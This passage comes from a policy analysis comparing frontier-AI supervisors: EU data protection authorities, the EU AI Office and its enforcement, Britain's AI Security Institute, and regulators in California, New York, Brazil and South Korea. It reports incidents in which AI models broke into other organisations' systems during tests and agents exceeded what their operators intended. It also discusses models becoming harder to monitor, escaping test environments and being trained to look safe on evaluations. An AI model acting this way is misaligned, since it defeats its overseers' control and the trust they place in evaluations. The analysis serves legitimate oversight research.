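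France gave its DPA, the CNIL, one of the widest roles in the EU. Pinto reports that the CNIL would supervise 15 areas of AI use under a scheme with 17 market surveillance authorities, up to three of which may share an area. Króliński counts 14 bodies instead of 17. The directorate for consumer protection and competition would coordinate the others. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that a centre for digital regulation and the cybersecurity agency, both state bodies with technical staff, would support all of them.

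That shared support is a sensible answer to the shortage of engineers, because a DPA could keep its legal role and borrow people to examine the software. For frontier models, however, the borrowed engineers would do nearly all the difficult work, and the main argument for having a DPA direct them would be its independence.

Pinto describes the CNIL as open to dialogue with businesses and Germany's DPA as cautious and demanding, and suggests that some governments may not trust DPAs with AI. Italy fits this explanation, since the Garante had been willing to confront developers. If this explanation is right, governments may have passed over some DPAs for being too strict, even though the usual complaint about GDPR enforcement is that it is too lax. But Pinto offers no such explanation for Czechia or Lithuania, and a government may simply prefer an agency it already controls.

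### How long the appointments took

| Country | Lead body | New or existing | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Digital agency | Existing | Law in force on 2 August 2025 |
| Italy | Cybersecurity agency | Existing | Law in force on 10 October 2025 |
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | Existing, with a new chamber | Law in force on 29 July 2026 |
| Spain | AESIA | New, created in 2023 | Final designation pending in spring 2026 |
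| France | Consumer protection directorate | Existing | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
| Luxembourg | DPA | Existing | Bill from December 2024 still pending in June 2026 |
| Poland | AI commission | New | Lower house passed the law on 11 June 2026 |

The speed of the legislature affected how soon a country designated its regulator more than the type of regulator did. Existing bodies were among both the earliest and the latest to be designated. Luxembourg's DPA already had staff, a budget and offices, but the bill to appoint it spent at least 18 months in parliament. Spain created its agency in 2023, well before the deadline, but the agency still lacked its final designation in spring 2026.

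One practical advantage of an established body is that it can start work informally. When the German law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) was already running an AI help desk for companies, with an online tool that estimates how risky a system is. Poland's commission had no staff to do the same.

These dates cannot show which regulators enforce well, because the postponed rules for high-risk systems don't apply anywhere yet.

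### The EDPS in two roles

The AI Act appointed the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) as the AI regulator for the EU's own institutions. Wiewiórowski, then head of the EDPS, told members of the European Parliament in March 2026 that many early readers took this as a hint that national governments should choose their data protection authorities too. Most governments didn't, which he attributed mainly to the scope of "the market". The EDPS supervises a limited group of public bodies, whereas a national authority has to deal with every company that sells AI in its country.

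The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the clearest test so far of one body enforcing both data protection law and the AI Act. It enforces both against the same EU institutions, and will assess certain biometric and emotion-recognition systems before those institutions use them. The EDPS must also follow the Act when it uses AI.

The EDPS responded by creating a separate AI unit, which has its own head and is organisationally independent of the data protection staff. Some of the unit's officers came from other units, and the rest are new recruits. The EDPS could hire the recruits because the European Parliament helped it during the budget negotiations. So the AI work drew people away from existing tasks, as crowding-out theory predicts, though extra money reduced the effect.

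The separation also reduces the savings that DPAs promised from combining the roles. Suppose Europol, the EU's police agency, wants to use a new face-matching system. The AI unit may obtain technical documents that the data protection staff also want. The EDPS is considering new rules of procedure for such cases because each role has its own powers and guarantees of independence. Access to information must also be strictly necessary and respect confidentiality. As a data protection authority, the EDPS is on its own list of fundamental rights authorities, so one part of the office may have to make a formal request to another.

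A formal request at least leaves a record if the two teams disagree about the face-matching system. Europol would deal with two sets of officials from the same institution and might have to answer two sets of questions.

So far the AI unit's work has been cooperative. The EDPS built a network of AI contacts across the institutions and asked them to list systems that might be high-risk. Most of the systems they listed were in security, justice and employment. Before the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, the EDPS asked the institutions to check for prohibited practices, and they reported none. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the institutions were checking themselves.

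A frontier developer would be much less accommodating than an EU agency, because it has trade secrets to protect and competitors to beat. The EDPS also does not yet know whether it has the technical skills and staff to run a full "sandbox", in which institutions can try out AI systems under its guidance. It launched a pilot partly to find out. Helping a willing public body follow the rules is far easier than testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

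## The EU AI Office as a specialist regulator

The Commission founded the AI Office in January 2024, more than two years before the Office could compel frontier developers to do anything. In its founding decision, the European Commission (2024) expected the Office to play a key role in testing models and enforcing the rules. According to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?*, the Office was also meant to help European startups and smaller companies develop trustworthy AI. It is part of DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital technologies, and has had both jobs since it was founded.

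The Commission presented the Office, which had five units, on 29 May 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. Four of the five unit heads were in place by then or soon after, but Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* reported that the Office still lacked a head of AI safety and a lead scientific adviser, the two posts that mattered most for frontier models. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is now the lead scientific adviser.

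The Office spent much of its first year organising the Code of Practice, the voluntary rulebook for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*, and the finished Code appeared in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires signatories to set out in advance how much risk they would accept. An official can check compliance with that requirement more easily than with the AI Act's general duty to assess and reduce risks.

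Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta didn't. Christoph notes that the Commission promised signatories more trust and warned other developers to expect more requests for information. But in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, including a training-data summary that the law already required.

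In June 2026 the European Commission added a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and specialists in cyberattacks and model evaluation. A third of the members can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Most members have university jobs, so they advise the Office but give it few full working days.

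### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels that the Office had just opened for outsiders when its powers began on 2 August 2026. Anyone can report a suspected breach involving an AI system that the Office supervises. People who work with AI developers can report violations securely, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer.

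The public's complaint tool covers systems such as chatbots, but not the models inside them. This should spare the Office's model evaluators some of the complaints that take up so much time at data protection authorities (DPAs). The AI Act also requires market surveillance authorities only to take complaints into account, a weaker duty than the GDPR's.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, found the title misleading. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties.

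Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

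AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received questions. Euractiv gives the same number for the copyright questions alone, so the number of developers that had to answer questions about safety may be much smaller.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and that Google said the same of a Gemini model in September. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a Commission spokesman told developers on 11 September to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

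OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Several Chinese companies also received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control, whether humans can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

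By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December it was still assessing replies and had not announced any evaluation, fine or restriction.

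None of the DPAs' actions on generative AI had examined how a developer contains its models. The Office asked about this almost immediately because its mandate covers it. But so far it has relied on what companies choose to write down. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about their test results and how much computing power they use.

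### How many people work on frontier models?

Published figures for the Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140 because they count different groups. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a combined staff of 71 in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two in 2027.

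| Group | Staff | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Office | More than 140 | June 2026 |
| AI Safety unit | More than 40 | June 2026 |
| AI Safety unit | 36 | July 2026 |
| AI Safety unit plus Regulation and Compliance unit | 71 | About August 2026 |
| The same two units, if the Commission fills every planned post | About 111 | End of 2027 |
| Pour Demain's recommendation for supervising GPAI models | At least 160 | 2030 |

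The two figures for the safety unit differ slightly, perhaps because a few people left between June and July or because one count includes temporary staff. A staff of 36, including managers, works out to nine people for each of the four risks that the Code always requires developers to assess.

Pour Demain is a think tank whose report Christoph cites. To reach its figure of 160, the two units would need to add about 49 people between 2028 and 2030, or roughly 16 a year. The gap is probably wider, because Pour Demain's figure covers only general-purpose models, while the compliance unit also deals with other AI. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement and co-wrote the open letter, so it is not neutral. But five members of the European Parliament from different political groups also warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

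### What an evaluation requires

To test whether a model can break into a company's network without human help, for example, the Office's staff need a realistic test network, software that lets the model run commands, and a way to score what it achieves. They also need a version of the model without its trained refusals, because a refusal may only show that the safeguards work, and a thief who copied the weights could remove them.

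Security specialists can design this test, but it takes biologists to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would help a novice. Machine-learning engineers have to run the model and get the best performance out of it, and lawyers have to make sure the findings would survive a court challenge.

Computing matters because models don't give the same performance every time. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the testers see no success in n attempts is

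(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model succeeds at a task in one of every 20 attempts on average, testers who run ten attempts will see no successes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). To bring that below 5%, they need about 60 attempts, which require six times as much computing. Each attempt may take the model hours, and the testers have to repeat the exercise for every task and every important new version.

A developer could frustrate such a test by allowing only slow or limited access. To prevent this, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission set minimum speeds and demand any level of access that the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise the developer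 could learn which tests the Office uses and train its next model to look safe on them.

Before appointing outside experts, the Office must consider whether they have had contracts with a developer during at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may cast doubt on some of the best candidates, because people often learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them. The Office has also sought outside technical help through a tender that included the safety of AI agents, according to the European Commission.

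### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) widened the AI Office's responsibilities for AI products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Office gained its powers over models. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, citing delays in appointing national authorities and a lack of technical standards.

The final law postponed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

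The Office's exclusive competence now depends on whether a product and its underlying model come from the same company or corporate group. The Office would supervise a tool for ranking job applicants that OpenAI sold and ran on its own model, but a national authority would supervise an identical tool that a recruitment firm built on OpenAI's model. National authorities remain responsible for a few areas, including systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves.

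The amended Article 75, published by the European Commission, also gives the Office a good deal of administrative work. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. These companies report serious incidents involving their high-risk systems to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The Office is responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale, although it must delegate the tests to accredited bodies, and the companies pay for them.

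All this makes the Office less specialised. Its staff now have to think about chatbot labels and hiring tools as well as loss of control, and Christoph warned that the extra duties would worsen its shortage of resources. Complaints about chatbots could also draw attention away from frontier safety, as they might at a DPA, unless the Office's managers protect the safety unit.

The Office's enforcement of the ban on sexual images could also overlap with work a DPA is already doing. X is one of the very large platforms whose AI the Office supervises, and Ireland's DPA has been investigating images from X's chatbot, Grok, since February.

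The amendments could help the Office investigate some AI products. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the AI Act gives the Commission no direct power to interview people or inspect premises unless it acts as a market surveillance authority. The Office now has that role for many more products. It could end up with stronger powers to investigate a developer's chatbot than to investigate the model it runs on.

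### Are the Commission's own cases faster?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is a test of whether central enforcement removes delay. The Commission supervises the largest platforms directly, much as it supervises frontier developers. The platforms' duties began in August 2023, and there too the Commission started by requesting information. It sent requests to 17 companies at once in January 2024, according to Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). That March it sent Microsoft's search engine Bing a request about generative AI. When Bing didn't answer, the Commission waited until May and then gave it ten days to reply, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*.

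Four of the Commission's early cases ended as follows.

| Case | Opened | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3 |
| AliExpress's controls on illegal products | March 2024 | Binding commitments on some points, June 2025 | 15 |
| TikTok's public archive of advertisements | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 22 |
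| X's blue ticks, advertising archive and data access for researchers | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 |

The GDPR case about Facebook's advertising lasted 55 months. The X case took 24, less than half as long. No other authority had to approve a draft, and no dispute went to a board. But 24 months is close to the 26 that the GDPR's new deadlines will allow for a disputed case, and several generations of frontier models could still be released in that time. Centralising seems to remove the wait for other regulators, but not the time needed for the investigation and the company's defence.

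Even that may be too favourable, because the table omits cases that are still open. The Commission fined X without resolving the part of the case about illegal content. The fastest case was quick because TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. Anyone with an account could see how X sold its blue ticks, whereas finding a model's dangerous abilities takes expert testing. Christoph adds that the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition cases.

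In an emergency, the Commission's rules for AI Act proceedings let it order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it formally opens a case. It must first make a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law, and there must be an urgent risk of serious harm. A DPA's urgent measures apply only in its own country and last up to three months. In an ordinary case, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine.

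Four months of enforcement is too little to judge the Office by. At the same stage under the DSA, the Commission had just opened its case against X, and it issued its first fine two years later. The Office has shown that it will use its mildest power promptly and follow up with harder questions. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission would take a popular model off the market, or whether the courts would let it.

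### Independence, trade and hiring

The Office lacks the legal independence that every DPA has. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission and preserves its right to organise itself, so the commissioners could restructure the Office or overrule its staff. Judging by their names on the Commission's website, four of the Office's six units work mainly on promoting or applying AI. Even Abate's job combines model testing with support for innovation and adoption.

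The usual reply is that EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a national minister can't call off an investigation. That deals with one of the dangers that DPA independence guards against, but it doesn't help when the commissioners themselves put another goal, such as investment in European data centres, ahead of enforcement.

Trade is the most likely reason for them to hesitate. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and China. Recalling an American company's best model could lead to US tariffs on European cars. According to Uuk, the Commission is also pursuing a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and its president wants to bring the leading developers together to discuss slowing down. The Commission therefore needs goodwill from governments and companies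 that it may have to confront.

The Commission fined X despite criticism from Washington, so it can withstand some pressure. A national DPA has no trade talks to protect, but its government has jobs and tax revenue at stake, and a small country is easier to threaten than the EU.

Hiring may be harder to fix than either problem, because the Office recruits from the same small pool as the companies it supervises. Developers can offer far higher salaries and access to unreleased models, while the posts the Commission advertised this summer are contract positions. A DPA would face the same difficulty, probably with less computing and fewer technical colleagues to attract applicants. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired capable testers on public money, so it is possible. But a unit of 36 has few people to spare. If only two of them can run a biology evaluation and one leaves for a developer,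 the Office loses half its capacity for that work.

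## Sector regulators and the choices made outside the EU

A government that wants neither a stronger privacy regulator nor a new AI agency can rely on its existing regulators for banks, medicines, aviation and broadcasting. Britain does this for most AI, although it also set up a team to test frontier models. California, New York and South Korea each chose a different supervisor for frontier developers. Of the legislatures in these five jurisdictions, only Brazil's Senate has favoured a DPA.

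### What a sector regulator knows

Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for tumours in chest scans. A medicines regulator already knows how often doctors miss tumours without it, what sort of trial would show that it helps, and which manufacturers have been careless before. An AI regulator would have to learn all of that. Sector regulators also have strong leverage over their firms, because many can suspend the licence a firm needs to trade.

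If a bank unfairly turns down an applicant, the harm is much the same whether a clerk or a program decided, so it makes sense for one supervisor to look at both. The EU's AI Act follows this logic by generally leaving banks' AI to financial supervisors and the AI inside toys to the authorities that check toys.

Sector regulators can also prepare their industries for new models. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a New York regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful model may be a reason to update their risk assessments. That should help a bank defend itself, but it doesn't change the model.

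### Models that belong to no sector

Developers build a frontier model before anyone has decided what it is for. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, no bank, hospital or airline was involved. No sector regulator is responsible for the theft of a model's weights either, or for how a developer uses an unreleased model internally. After release, every industry may use the same model at once. A banking supervisor could tell banks to stop using it, but has no authority over criminals who use it.

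Duplicating tests is also expensive. If ten regulators each needed five people to test the same model, they would employ 50 people in total, more than the AI Safety unit of the EU's AI Office employs, and would run many of the same tests ten times.

Since January 2025, DORA, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, has let financial supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers if enough of the financial system depends on them. Cloud companies were the obvious targets, but a frontier AI developer might one day qualify. Supervisors would then check whether banks could keep working if the developer failed, but no one would yet be responsible for checking whether its model could help somebody design a pathogen.

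### Britain's existing regulators

Britain's approach dates from a 2023 white paper that gave regulators five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The principles have no legal force of their own, and each regulator applies them in its own field using its existing powers. The government still described its approach this way in September 2026, when it told the House of Lords that existing regulators would handle most AI systems "at the point of use", according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

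The Information Commissioner, Britain's DPA, is one of these regulators and has no authority over the others. One of its best-known AI cases concerned My AI, Snap's chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. In October 2023 the Commissioner provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks to users, including children. Snap redid the assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, but the case was about Snap's handling of personal data, not what OpenAI's model could do.

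Since 2020 the Commissioner has worked with the competition and communications regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the financial conduct regulator joined in 2021. For a year from April 2024, the four ran a pilot service that let a company ask one question about a new product and get a joint answer. The EU's DPAs had argued that companies would receive fewer contradictory orders if one body enforced both privacy and AI law. The forum tries to achieve the same benefit without merging the regulators, but it has no powers of its own, and none of its members is responsible for frontier safety.

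Some members of parliament think this arrangement leaves too many gaps. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists fragmented regulation among the problems with existing protections. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain. Such a body would regulate the developer as well as the hospital or bank that uses its model.

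### The AI Security Institute

Britain addresses frontier AI through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body set up inside the government in 2023 that tests models before and after release. It studies whether models can help with cyberattacks, resist human control or manipulate people, and how well developers' safeguards work.

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding is more than twice the annual budget of Ireland's DPA, and its technical staff is two to three times the size of the AI Office's safety unit. The institute has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion, so its researchers can run large experiments. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly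 two years' funding at the current rate.

The science ministry then in charge of the institute reported that by the spring of 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers (DSIT, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and say it attracts top technical people despite paying less than private companies. This is the best evidence that a public body can hire frontier evaluators, something many DPAs would struggle to do. But the institute can offer recruits access to unreleased models and a hundred colleagues doing similar work, which a DPA that hired five engineers could not.

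All this depends on the developers' consent, because the institute can't compel anyone to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is short compared with a GDPR case, but if a developer had released a model in that time, the institute would have lost its chance to test it before release.

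The obvious remedy is a law that requires access, as the EU has. But developers may speak more freely to researchers than to a body that can fine them, and a company facing a formal demand will have lawyers check every sentence of its reply. Voluntary access can still fail even when relations are friendly, as the EU's evaluators found before they had any power to punish a developer.

#### An incident at the institute itself

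Testing dangerous models can itself be dangerous. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute reported an incident over the summer of 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described it to parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. After discovering the incident, it stopped the work, investigated and published the results. It is now tightening limits on internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

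Any regulator that starts running such tests would take on the same risk. A DPA's experience protecting confidential files is useful, but it doesn't include containing a model that could act to get out of its test environment.

#### Independence from ministers and developers

The institute has much less formal independence than a DPA. It is part of the government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, according to its website. This closeness has advantages, since few DPAs could get a head of government's attention as quickly as the institute did in November 2026. On 29 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham quoted the letter to members of parliament the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*,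 2026).

Parliament has had more trouble reaching the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute left its request for a meeting in July unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date during a recess. A DPA is legally independent and usually has to report to the public, while a research team inside a department answers mainly to its minister.

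The government also has financial ties to the companies whose models the institute tests. HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new public laboratory for AI and biosecurity with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, alongside £100 million from the government. The laboratory is separate from the institute and may do valuable work, but a minister who had to restrict one of those models would be acting against a donor to a government project.

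### Britain still has no frontier AI law

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should handle most AI and named data protection among the rules that already applied (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The incidents of summer 2026 made ministers more open to legislation. In September Narayan (2026) told a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

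The strongest case for a law came on 18 November from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute "is not a regulator" and lists ten gaps in Britain's framework. They include no statutory access to models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a release. EU law already covers much of this. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

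The first gap on the committee's list, and perhaps the hardest to fill, is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of parliament, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A regulator can't easily enforce a duty to prevent harm if nobody has said how much risk is too much.

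Ministers want to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree common safeguards before they introduce a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports. A practical reason for seeking international agreement first is that foreign companies make most of the leading models, and the Commons committee describes those companies as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would find it harder to control how a company in California trains one.

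### California's emergency office

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

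Developers report serious safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. How far the EU's AI Act applies to internal use is disputed.

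California could have chosen its privacy agency instead of its emergency office. Voters created the privacy agency in 2020, and it has written rules on automated decisions. The emergency office usually handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes, and that experience suits the kind of harm the law is about. If a model helped someone attack a water supply, the office would already know which hospitals, utilities and police forces to call.

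The emergency office can receive warnings, but SB 53 gives it no power to test models or halt a release, so it is not a full regulator. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation in court. California therefore has nobody whose job is to examine a model between the warning and a lawsuit.

### New York's office in the financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its supervisor will be DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office registers large frontier developers and will oversee incident reports, while the attorney general has set up a separate unit to enforce the law.

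A financial regulator is used to examining large, secretive companies, though it has no special knowledge of biological weapons. It already requires banks to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and the RAISE Act gives frontier developers the same deadline, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Keshav Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential reports on frontier AI through a platform that financial regulators already use (*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, 2026).

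This resembles the "competence center" that Novelli and colleagues suggested for Germany, a specialist team inside an established authority. It also shows that a new office needs little to start clerical work. Spangler reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) that DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026. By mid-November it had opened its registration portal, probably with help from its host's lawyers and computer systems. DIGIT would need many more people to judge companies' safety tests, which is much harder than registering the companies. Spangler adds that, according to the governor, the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

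New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion about 200 times as much. A large developer could treat New York's fine as a minor expense, although it would probably care more about the publicity and what a court case might force it to disclose.

Federal law could still override both states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a national law to replace many of them. An executive order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. In November 2026 New York was still preparing to enforce its law.

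### Brazil's data protection authority

Brazil comes closest to making a DPA responsible for overseeing frontier AI. The AI bill that its Senate passed in December 2024 would create a national system of regulators, with the country's DPA, the ANPD, as coordinator. The central bank, the health regulator and others would supervise AI in their own industries. The Chamber of Deputies, which can change the text, had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

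The most important clause for frontier AI in the Senate's text would give the ANPD full regulatory powers over AI in any economic activity that has no regulator of its own. The bill also contains duties for general-purpose AI. Since frontier models don't belong to any one industry, much of the responsibility for them would probably fall to the ANPD, more because no other regulator has it than because the ANPD knows how to test models.

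The ANPD's record looks like that of the more active European DPAs. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' public posts, with a daily fine if the company refused. It was worried about the legal basis, poor information for users and children's data. It lifted the ban about two months later, after Meta agreed to tell users more and make objecting easier. The ANPD can therefore act quickly against a powerful company, but in this case it dealt with the same questions as the Italian and Irish authorities.

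A 2025 law also made the ANPD responsible for protecting children online, and the government turned it into a full regulatory agency that September, with plans for 200 specialist posts. Those specialists would have to divide their time between privacy, children's safety and whatever AI work parliament adds. The European authorities' experience with complaints suggests that work on frontier models could be left until last unless the ANPD gives it a separate team.

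### South Korea's ministry and privacy commission

South Korea splits the work by subject. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts the science ministry in charge of AI safety. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for dealing with incidents. The threshold for these models is 10²⁶ operations, as in California. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

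The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's DPA, keeps its powers over the same companies. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the commission's recommendation, about two weeks after the commission began asking questions. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed in April after the company changed its privacy policy.

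The commission also dealt with the ChatGPT leak that prompted Italy's order in March 2023, and fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (less than $3,000) for reporting it late. Both authorities were DPAs and had much the same facts, but their laws were different, and so was how boldly they chose to use them.

South Korea gives each body the work it knows. The arrangement's weak point is the independence of the ministry, which also promotes the country's AI industry. The EU's AI Office has the same conflict, but in South Korea a minister runs the regulator directly. The ministry gets some of its technical help from an AI safety institute that was founded in November 2024 and is part of a state-funded research institute.

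### The five tests compared

The table applies the tests of legal reach, technical skill, speed, independence and resources to the main frontier supervisor in each place.

| Supervisor | Legal reach | Technical skill | Speed | Independence | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | None; tests with consent | High; over 100 technical staff | Can test before release | Part of the government | £66 million a year |
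| California: emergency services office | Receives reports; cannot test or halt models | In disasters, not models | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Under the governor, but an elected attorney general enforces | A new task for an existing office |
| New York: DIGIT | Registration and reports | Still hiring | Reports within 72 hours | Part of a state department, but an elected attorney general enforces | First full-time hire in September 2026 |
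| Brazil: ANPD, under the Senate's bill | Broad where no other regulator exists | In data protection | Stopped Meta's training by urgent order | Legally autonomous | 200 planned posts for all its work |
| South Korea: science ministry | Can investigate and order corrections; tiny fines | Some, through a safety institute | No fines for at least the first year | Low; run by a minister | A large ministry with many other tasks |

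None of the five bodies in the table combines strong legal powers with a large team of testers. Britain's institute has such a team and is the only one that has examined dozens of frontier models. The only DPA scores best on independence, which fits the European evidence.

This table is a poor basis for ranking the countries. A $1 million fine means something different in the United States than in South Korea, because a company in the United States may also face private lawsuits over the same event. Britain's institute benefits from London's AI industry and close ties with American security agencies. Brazil couldn't gain either advantage by copying the institute's staffing plan. The records are also very short. California's law is eleven months old, and New York's hasn't taken effect.

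Waiting for longer records may not help much, because the harms that matter most are rare. Suppose a country with a poor regulator has a 2% chance of an AI disaster each year, and a good regulator would cut that to 1%. (Nobody knows the real figures.) The chance of going ten years without a disaster would be 82% with the poor regulator and 90% with the good one. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that a regulator was good.

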